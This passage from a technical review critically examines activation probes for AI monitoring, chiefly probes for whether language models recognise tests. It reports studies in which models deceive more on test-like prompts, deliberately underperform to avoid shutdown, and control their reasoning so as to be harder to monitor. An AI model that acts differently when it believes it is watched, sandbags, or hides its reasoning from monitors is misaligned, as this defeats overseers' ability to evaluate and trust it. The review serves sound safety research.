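This loss matters more when the monitored texts all come from one source. A probe along u with an adjusted threshold would then reach 84%, so the projection makes the monitor worse. If the texts mix both sources, the source signal swamps the first number anyway, and with a cosine of 0.6 no linear probe does noticeably better than 79%.

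Without the harmless machine-written texts, the builder could only compare the two training classes. The difference between their averages points along (3.6, 0.8) and includes the harm signal. Removing that direction to erase the source would give both classes the same average. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can then predict the label better than a constant guess.

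With a slanted projection, the accuracy is still 79%. This projection moves each point parallel to v until it reaches the line through u, instead of setting the first number to zero. The harm signal keeps its full length of 1, but the noise along that line grows to 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the ratio of signal to noise is still 0.8. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove more generally that if one retrains a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights, all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions. With such a penalty, which many probes use, their slanted projection did better than two others when the concept and the label were strongly correlated.

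Real source signals occupy many directions, and removing them can have side effects. When Fomin removed 16 dataset directions, accuracy on unseen datasets fell slightly. When Ying and colleagues erased the truth signal for some kinds of statement, their probes failed on some of the other kinds but still worked on the rest.

### What each option needs

| Option | Labels beyond the training set | Computation | Access |
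|---|---|---|---|
| Combining layers | None | A larger probe | Activations from several layers |
| Choosing components by search | Safety labels from the target | Many small probes, once | Activations |
| Choosing components with a language model | None | Two ratings per component, once | Activations and training texts |
| Classification suffix | None | New activations for the training set, then 29 extra tokens per prompt | The running model |
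| Contrast score | None | Two short inserted replies per check | The running model |
| Removing a source direction | Source labels for texts with the same safety label | One small calculation, once | Activations |

Someone with only saved activations can't add a suffix, but can combine layers if activations from several layers were saved. An operator who controls the running model can add a suffix with little extra computation. David and Fomin attach it to the model's stored computations for the user's message and discard it once the probe has run, so the model's reply doesn't change. Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitoring question could prompt a deceptive model to hide what it is doing, whereas an ordinary probe would not.

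A team that can label even a few dozen examples from its own traffic should probably add them to the training data before trying any of these methods, since 32 such examples were enough to improve the high-stakes probe built by McKenzie's team. The team also needs to check the probe's performance on each source separately after any change. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully left the average AUROC almost unchanged but lowered the AUROC on Mosscap from 0.828 to 0.634.

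## Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Balancing or removing source signals can't fully solve the problem for probes of evaluation awareness, which must detect signs of a test without responding only to its format. Researchers have used these probes to support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode a prompt's format | Benchmark-style and conversational prompts get different scores |
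| A probe can decode a prompt's test purpose | Tests and real requests get different scores even when they share a format and the same kinds of source |
| The model's behaviour depends on recognising a test | Changing the recognition, but not the task, changes the replies |

Whether a prompt is a test depends on why the sender sent it. If a researcher running a test and a student send the same maths problem, word for word, the model's activations are identical and no probe can tell the two apart. At best, a probe can detect cues that tend to accompany tests.

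### A probe built from yes-or-no questions

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The one that transferred best came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They ran each question with the answer yes and with the answer no, and recorded the activation at the answer. The probe's direction is the average difference between the two activations, scaled to length 1. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto this direction and took the mean.

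The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment" in the Situational Awareness Dataset, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because they picked the best of 80 layers on the same dataset and tested the random directions only at that layer, which favoured the probe. Length and special characters are also weak baselines, since neither can separate a maths exercise from a request for a travel guide.

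They then applied the probe to four sets of deception tests. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, 94% of those on deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of a set in which an AI has an incentive to lie. The researchers inferred that many safety tests may already look artificial to models. But these percentages depend on a threshold set on another dataset, and thresholds often transfer badly. Their own reading of the highest and lowest scores also suggests that format influenced the results. Test-like prompts tended to be more structured, and the real requests that the probe mistook for tests included benchmark-style exercises, such as finding the three least common values in a list.

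To test whether behaviour depends on this direction, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated for dangerous knowledge and should answer badly to avoid a shutdown. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, or about two percentage points. Adding a few sentences telling the model that it was in deployment and did not face a shutdown recovered 83% of it, bringing accuracy back to about 51%. The model clearly responded to the prompt's description of its situation, but apparently not through the probe's direction.

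### Crossing purpose with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova separated a prompt's purpose from its format with four sets of prompts. Two sets are the usual ones: benchmark questions, and real requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The third set contains tests in a conversational format, which are opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues. The fourth contains real requests in a test format, which DeepSeek-V3 produced by rewriting ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

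The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. It trained only on the two usual sets, which had matching lengths. A second probe trained on all four sets, so each format appeared in both classes. The last two columns give the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
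|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Real use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the format in all four rows. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT requests in academic language without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so tone was not the cause. The result was also nearly the same at every layer reported, with the figure for rewritten requests staying between 94.3% and 94.6%.

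Whether 94.5% is an error rate depends on what the probe is meant to measure. A real request with four answer options attached looks like a test, and a model that recognises tests by their format would also mistake it for one. The probe misidentifies the sender's purpose, but it may correctly identify how the model classifies the prompt.

### What the repaired probe may have learned

Format no longer predicts the label, but the source still does. The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% therefore may not show that the probe learned the underlying concept, which is how Devbunova describes it. Among the prompts in benchmark format, every test comes from an existing benchmark and every "real" request comes from DeepSeek-V3, so the probe could separate them by authorship alone. Among the conversational prompts, every test comes from MuTual and every real request from ShareGPT. The MuTual lines are also shorter,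 because the length matching covered only the two usual sets.

The test data can't reveal this shortcut because they are a random fifth of the same four datasets. A probe that had memorised which sources count as tests could produce the same figures.

The probe's perfect score on MuTual more likely shows that it learned to recognise MuTual than that it learned to recognise tests. Each prompt is the opening line of a dialogue, without the rest of the dialogue or the question about it, so a model has little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova calls these lines an approximation. The same probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are benchmarks.

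A stricter experiment would have one model rewrite both tests and real requests into both formats, and would then evaluate the probe on benchmarks and a rewriting model not used in its training. If the AUROC fell to 0.5, a linear probe could not distinguish these tests from real requests without cues from format and source.

### Sixteen matched pairs

Another way to keep format out of a probe is to train it on pairs of sentences that differ only in their words about testing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 such pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, they averaged the difference in last-token activations across the pairs. They then used the resulting direction to separate prompts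 in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe, from real requests in WildChat. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction, because the two sentences in each pair match in style and content. That argument applies to how they built the direction, but not to how they tested it. The test prompts came from MASK and WildChat, which differ in topic, style and length, and a direction that overlaps with any of those differences will separate them to some extent. They also report the layer that performed best on the test prompts, which inflates the result further.

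A more serious problem is that the score's sign changes between benchmarks, which should not happen if the direction represents test purpose. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the WildChat prompts scored as more test-like than the MASK prompts. In Nemotron, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, and a decision rule that the researchers had set using two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, was reversed on MASK.

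The researchers also compared the probe score for each prompt with what the model wrote. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 outputs per model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changed its answer because it suspected a test). The rank correlation between this rating and the probe score did not exceed 0.19 at any layer of any model, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher peak correlation.

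This is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because at least 94% of each model's outputs were rated 0, which leaves little variation to correlate. The ratings also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With a looser scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 found some awareness in 57% to 67% of outputs from the post-trained Olmo models, compared with 3% to 6% on the stricter scale. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that got a high rating only on the looser scale, and just four explicitly mentioned evaluation.

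Steering gave a clearer result. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by about 1.5 points on Qwen3-8B and 0.2 on Olmo3-32B, so the direction can make a model write more about tests. These ratings don't measure whether a model that recognises a test becomes more honest or more cautious.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

None of these experiments had a ground truth for whether the model took a particular prompt for a test. Dataset labels don't supply it, since a user may be trying out a jailbreak and a benchmark question may pass for an ordinary request. Asking the model changes the prompt, and its unprompted remarks are an incomplete record. The UK AI Security Institute found that from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate of unprompted remarks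 fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, who cite those figures, trained a model to supply the missing label. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it. Donnelly and colleagues built theirs from Qwen3.5-27B:

1. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are under evaluation.
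2. They collected the resulting model's outputs and had another model delete any reasoning about tests or about the symbol.
3. They trained the model to prefer the edited outputs, so that it kept writing § but rarely explained why.

The next table shows how often the symbol appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100 model, and when it also included a sentence stating that the model was or was not being evaluated.

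| Prompts | X100 only | "Under evaluation" | "Not being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real requests) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated office scenarios) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The questions are the same in every column, so the symbol responds to the stated purpose and not just to format. When no purpose is stated, it appears mostly on exam-like questions. It tends to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model's output mentions a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those where the output suggests that the user is testing the model (−0.09). It hardly ever appears in the office scenarios, even when the model has been told about the evaluation. The symbol is therefore useful for measuring whether the model recognises exam-like questions,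 but much less useful for the elaborate scenarios in many safety tests.

Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes against this label. They built all ten on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what § means. Four came from contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs Heidari and colleagues used, and six came from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test. The probes had to separate answers with the symbol from answers without it within a single benchmark, so recognising the benchmark did not help. For comparison, they also scored 12 neutral directions, choosing the layers for these as they had for the probes.

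The figures are median AUROCs over four benchmarks. The last column is the level that only the top 5% of neutral directions exceed.

| Where the probe reads | Best of ten probes | Probe from the 16 pairs | Neutral directions, mean | Neutral directions, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | 0.609 | 0.451 | 0.511 | 0.645 |
| Just before the reasoning | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.692 |
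| Start of the reasoning | 0.641 | 0.466 | 0.497 | 0.662 |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 0.542 | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.559 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.518 | 0.561 |

The best of the ten scores, 0.661, is modestly better than guessing but unremarkable compared with the scores of the neutral directions. Across all 11 positions that the researchers tested, 8 of the 110 scores exceed the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores, and chance alone would produce about five or six. Five of the eight occur at the end of the reasoning, where there may be a weak signal. This comparison is rough because 12 neutral directions are too few to estimate a 95th percentile precisely.

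Scores also vary widely around the medians. The probe with the median of 0.661 scored 0.794 on WildChat and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two sets that contain deliberate hints of a test. BBH also has its own shortcut, since whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so even a comparison within one benchmark needs a surface baseline.

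The 16-pair direction separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC above 0.7 in the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, but here it was at chance just before the reasoning. The models and the choice of layer differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the most likely explanation is that much of the earlier score came from differences between the two datasets.

Yet steering activations along the same direction raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. Heidari and colleagues also found a direction that changes what the model writes but barely predicts it. A successful steering experiment is therefore poor evidence that a probe's score measures whether the model recognises a test.

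Fine-tuning may have put the probes at a disadvantage by changing how the model represents tests. Other methods did not do much better. The Jacobian Lens (J-Lens), which reads activations as words, reached a median of 0.717 just before the reasoning, but this was the best result from 22 ways of reading it.

### Rewriting tests until they look real

One way to test whether behaviour depends on recognition is to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, used the probe by Nguyen and colleagues to do this with 371 role-play prompts:

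1. Score each prompt with the probe.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions that should look like real requests.
3. Keep the version that the probe rates closest to real use, or the original if no version improves on it.
4. Give both prompts to six models, and have judge models label the replies as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

On average, deceptive replies fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest replies and refusals each rose by about 13. The drop in deceptive replies ranged from 39 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 3 for gpt-oss-20b. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these models deceive more when a prompt looks like a test.

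The method is circular if the probe responds to format. The instructions given to Claude describe real requests as shorter and less structured, and ask it to remove lists, labels and formatting. That description comes from patterns Nguyen and colleagues saw in the scores of the same probe, which is also used to choose the winning version. A higher score may therefore mean only that the formatting is gone, and it can't confirm that a model now takes the prompt for a real request.

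As a control, Xiong and colleagues perturbed sentences at random. After this, 15.1% of prompts fell on the real-use side of the threshold, compared with 14.8% of the originals and 26.4% of the chosen rewrites. The control shows that not every change to a prompt raises its score, but a detector that responded only to format would also pass it. Nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts remained on the test side, even though behaviour changed a great deal.

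A more mundane explanation is that the rewrites changed the task. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. Claude stayed in character and invented technical problems. In the rewrite, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude replied honestly. A model can respond differently when playing a character with a motive to lie than when advising someone, even if it doesn't recognise a test. The change in task could also explain why Llama's refusals rose from 0 to 83, since many rewrites openly ask for help deceiving someone.

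Xiong and colleagues found that larger gains in probe score were associated with more switches away from deception, but a more thorough rewrite could cause both. Comparing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the seven versions would be more informative, because both would usually be phrased as requests for advice.

Direct interventions on a model's reasoning have given mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues review one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The effect of recognising a test may well depend on the model and the behaviour.

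### Measurements in the laboratories

A developer can compare its tests with real traffic, which outside researchers usually can't. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives this breakdown of the turns in automated behavioural tests:

| Sign that the model suspects a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear sign in the activations | 9.4% |
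| Clear sign in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Statement in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would find awareness of a test in 1.1% of turns, while the activations show a clear sign of it in 6.8%. This difference is the usual argument for looking at activations. But the activation method also seems to miss a lot, because it found no clear sign of suspicion in about three quarters of the turns where the model stated it. The method may have been applied to the wrong tokens, or it may not be very sensitive. The model could therefore have recognised a test in more than 6.8% of turns.

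The newsletter *claude knows when youre testing it* reports that Anthropic's researchers translated a model's activations into short descriptions and looked for ones that referred to a test the model had not mentioned. They found such descriptions in 16% to 26% of safety-test transcripts and in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the rate.

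The low rate in real conversations is a valuable control because it shows that the method seldom raises false alarms on ordinary traffic. However, it does not show whether the method detects a prompt's purpose or its format. Safety tests differ from ordinary conversations in structure and subject, and rewriting them to be more realistic changes both their format and their apparent purpose. Prompts from real users who paste in exam questions would be a better comparison. If the method also reported a test on those prompts, either the method or the model itself would be responding to the format.

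Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of model internals in its discussion of how far to trust the alignment assessment. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The better a model can control its reasoning, the less its written reasoning can show about what it recognises, and the more an assessment has to rely on activations.

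Donnelly and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's contrast pairs on their model organism. The pair, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, describes the assistant either as talking with a user or as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation. Just before the reasoning, the resulting direction had a median AUROC of 0.555, well below the 0.692 needed to rank in the top 5% of neutral directions. A direction that fails on Qwen could still work on Claude, but a laboratory can check this by scoring neutral directions on its own model, choosing the layers in the same way.

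## Comparing evaluation awareness between models

If larger models are better at recognising tests, safety tests will become less informative as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness rises with size according to a power law, so every tenfold increase in size multiplies the awareness score by the same factor. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used almost the same method on 11 models and found no steady rise. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell as the models got larger.

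Much of the score depends on how the researcher words the prompts that define the probe, but comparisons like these treat it as a property of the model.

### The same questions, opposite trends

Both studies built a probe for every layer from the yes-or-no questions by Nguyen and colleagues and applied it to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half with the label "testing" and half with the label "deployment". A model's score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in any layer ℓ:

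score = max over ℓ of |AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5|.

An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts as much as one of 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method on a subset of these prompts and lists results for 36 versions of open models.

| Study | Models | Correlation of score with log size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 15 | +0.60 | +0.13 to +0.85 |
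| Manek | 11 | −0.55 | −0.86 to +0.07 |
| Nayan and colleagues | 36 | −0.05 | −0.37 to +0.28 |

The last two correlations come from the scores the studies list for each model. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the models as independent, while models in one family share much of their design and training. Even so, Manek's interval includes zero, so the evidence for a negative trend is weak.

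The choice of models also affects how strong a trend appears. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its scores followed an unusual pattern and earlier reports suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. But Qwen's scores also did not rise with model size, so excluding them makes the trend look stronger. Manek tested whether the models could complete the test prompts from memory and found no sign that they could.

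### Why a meaningless direction scores above zero

A direction that carries no information about testing still scores well above 0, because the score uses only the most extreme of many layers. Suppose the AUROC of such a direction is normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its median distance from 0.5 is 0.07 in a single layer, but the median of the largest distance is 0.14 among four independent layers and 0.18 among ten. Neighbouring layers are similar, so 28 layers give fewer than 28 independent chances of an extreme value, but the score still rises a lot.

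*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) lists the AUROC of every layer for six models, and the values vary erratically from layer to layer. In Gemma 3-4B, one layer reaches 0.75 between two layers at 0.44. In Phi-3-Medium, the highest AUROC is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.22. Phi-3-Medium's score would be 0.28, the distance from 0.22 to 0.5, and it would come from layers that rank the prompts in the opposite order to the layer at 0.73.

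These jumps also weaken a second claim about model size. Manek found that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël resampled the items and found that the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the worst. The best layer may still shift with size, but a single best layer per model is too unstable to show this.

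### Thirty-six framings

Noël's main experiment tested how much the score depends on the framing. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then paired them in all 36 ways. For each pair, Noël wrapped identical task texts in both framings and subtracted one framing's average activations from the other's, so only the framings could affect the resulting direction. Noël then scored every direction on the 400 prompts that the earlier studies had used.

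The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows three of the 36 pairs. All three have the same test framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching a trial.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
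| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first framing would conclude that awareness grows with size, but using only the third would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

Four points can easily produce an extreme correlation by chance. To check for this, Noël split the scoring prompts in half and computed each pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts. So the slopes are mostly reproducible on new prompts for these four models, but the check does not show that a framing would produce the same slope on four other models.

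Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations were again positive for some pairs of framings and negative for others, ranging from −0.62 to above +0.99 on Qwen3 and from −0.84 to above +0.99 on OLMo-2. They were positive for 58% of the pairs on Qwen2.5, 67% on Qwen3 and 83% on OLMo-2. Larger models may therefore tend to score somewhat higher, but a study with only one pair could easily find the opposite.

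A direction labeled "evaluation awareness" is also partly specific to one way of announcing a test. Two directions from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while pairs from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37.

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to framing. This goes too far, because both used the same set of yes-or-no questions. The experiment shows that other wording could have produced either sign, but the disagreement more likely comes from the choice of models, chance or details of the method.

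Such details can have large effects. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fit the published descriptions. They differed in which layers counted, whether blank tokens were included in the average, whether long prompts were truncated, and how the file encoded line breaks. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other component. At one point, changing only the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

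### Why more test items barely help

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological measurement that divides the variance in scores among its sources. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the main experiment.

Some of the remaining variance is harmless, because a framing that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the models' ranking. But different framings also rank the models differently. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.066 across the 36 pairs.

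The reliability of a ranking is the share of the relevant variance that comes from real differences between models:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)).

- σ²ₘ is the variance between models, averaged over framings and test items.
- σ²ₘw measures how much the differences between models change with the framing.
- σ²ₘᵢ measures how much they change with the test items.
- σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance.
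- k is the number of framing pairs, and n is the number of blocks of test items.

If σ²ₘ is set to 1, values of 46 for σ²ₘw, 3.4 for σ²ₘᵢ and 33 for σ²ᵣ reproduce Noël's published coefficients. With one framing pair and four blocks of items, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) = 1/56.1 = 0.018.

Ten times as many test items reduce only the last two terms. The 46 stays, and the reliability rises to just 0.021. Ten times as many framing pairs reduce the 46 to 4.6 and the last term to 0.8:

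1 / (1 + 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.8) = 0.14.

That is a large improvement but still far below 0.80, a conventional standard for reliable measurement. Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would be enough to reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. On OLMo-2, where the measured differences between models are larger, the formula gives ten pairs.

Nine or ten is therefore a minimum. With the values for Qwen2.5, a study would need at least 184 pairs even with unlimited test items. The 36 pairs are also less informative than 36 independent ones, because they reuse the same six framings on each side. When Noël took this into account, the requirement rose to 56 different test framings.

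### Control directions

Even a reliable score could measure something other than evaluation awareness, because the 400 scoring prompts are easy to separate by wording. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a baseline classifier on word counts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it had not seen. Words such as "choices" and "would" were associated with tests, while "write" and "message" were associated with real use. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

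Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on Gemma 2-9B's activations for the same prompts, then added instructions before or after each prompt. The model's own classifications became much worse, while the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. They conclude that the model's representation of testing survives changes in format. But the added instructions leave the original words in place, so a probe that had learned only those words could do equally well.

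To find out how much of a published score depends on the meaning of the yes-or-no questions, Noël built control directions. For question i, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations at the "test" and "not a test" answers. The control direction is

d = (1/N) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where N is the number of questions and each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The real direction has +1 everywhere. Random signs remove the consistent link with the meaning of the answer but keep the questions, the calculation and the choice of layer.

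Noël compared these controls with Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code has two ways of placing the questions in the prompt, with no record of which one produced those scores, so Noël tested both. In the eight comparisons, the average control direction reached 70% to 116% of the published score.

The 7B model's published score of 0.190 was below both control averages (0.203 and 0.220). The 0.5B model scored 0.211, about two standard deviations above the control average for one placement (0.148) but barely above the average for the other (0.206). No model exceeded its controls by two standard deviations with both placements.

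These results show that a direction with no consistent link to the concept can achieve most of the published score. The prompts differ in format and source, so many directions can separate them to some extent, and taking the maximum over layers then selects the most extreme result. The models may still be able to recognise tests.

### What remains of the scaling claim

The trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues held up better under the one correction that Noël could apply to it. Noël estimated how much each model's score owes to picking the best layer and subtracted that amount. The median reduction was 30% of the reported score, but the reductions hardly grew with model size, so the correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. With 15 models, the 95% interval for the corrected correlation is about 0.07 to 0.83, so a positive association remains in this set of models.

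That association is still limited to one set of questions and excludes Qwen. Noël did not build control directions for these models because that would have required running all 15, including one with 70 billion parameters. Two of the released score files from the earlier studies also seem to have their layers and items swapped, and whether a published trend with model size is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is right.

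Noël's 0.8% share and estimate of nine framings come from four models in one family, Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the share was 3.2% and the reliability with one framing pair was 0.067. On OLMo-2, they were 13.1% and 0.263. Framings still affected the differences between models more than test items did in both families, but by a factor of 7.7 on Qwen3 and 2.1 on OLMo-2, compared with 13.4 on Qwen2.5. The results also depend on which framings are used, since six near-identical ways of announcing a test would have produced less disagreement. The qualitative finding is therefore much better supported than any particular percentage.

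### Asking models directly

Researchers cannot read the activations of most commercial models, but they can ask the models to classify transcripts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use for *EvalDetectBench*. They wrote or adapted 20 questions, 17 of which ask directly about testing or real use, such as whether the interaction probably came from a benchmark or a production setting. The other three are indirect, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone.

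For each model, the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five questions. Each answer counts as 1 for a test and 0 for real use, and a transcript's score is the average over the chosen questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUROC. These figures cover 12 models, the newest released in March 2026.

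The results also depend on how the questions are worded. Choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with a fixed set from earlier work, but made no improvement for three of the six models. Different questions can also give different results for the same transcripts. When GPT-5.4 judged tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, a question about the motive behind the task gave an average score of 0.05, while one about its origin gave 1.00. One task was to make a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, with a note that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as a sign of a test, but GPT-5.4 treated the task as practical work.

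The model that wrote a transcript also affects how test-like other models judge it to be. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from each of the six. Every judge found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Having the judging model regenerate up to nine of the last messages barely reduced this share.

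The correction shifts the scores of each group of real-use transcripts towards those the judging model gives to transcripts from its own family. The final score is 90% the original and 10% the adjusted value, which limits noise from small groups. This raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the result with only same-family transcripts. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. The original scores average at most five yes-or-no answers, so many transcripts can share a score, and the correction moves only the real-use ones.

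The transcripts still contain other source cues. Agent sessions make up 44% of the real-use transcripts but only 24% of the test transcripts, so a classifier that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real use would reach an AUROC of 0.60. The tests also come from benchmarks, while much of the real-use data comes from shared chats and coding sessions, so models can tell the two sets apart by source instead of purpose. Some labels are also doubtful. The real-use set includes 20 red-team prompts, which people wrote to test a model, and material from a toxicity benchmark that also appears in the test set.

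Nayan and colleagues show how much such cues can matter. They asked 37 open models to classify 500 chat transcripts. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in model size, and instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. On the prompts from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which separate purpose from format, the best model reached only 0.622, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

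The explanations models write for their classifications also differ with model size. Singh and Chaudhary had another model sort the explanations of six open models. For the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of explanations cited formatting or artificial-looking details. For the two largest, with 12 and 14 billion, 60–66% did, and about a third cited a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose. Larger models may use better cues, or they may only write more sophisticated explanations.

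Direct questions and probes rank models differently. Across the models that Nayan and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two measures was −0.11. In Manek's study, Llama 3.2-1B had the highest probe AUROC, 0.873, but its answers to direct questions were 51% accurate, and it gave a usable answer to 60% of the prompts. A developer who reports that one model is more aware of tests than another therefore has to say which measure supports the claim.

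### What a comparison has to report

The same requirements apply when researchers compare stages in one model's training. Heidari and colleagues found that their probe separated tests from real requests better after supervised fine-tuning than in the base Olmo models. The probe's directions from the three later training stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. But all the directions came from one set of 16 sentence pairs, so the improvement might not appear with other wording.

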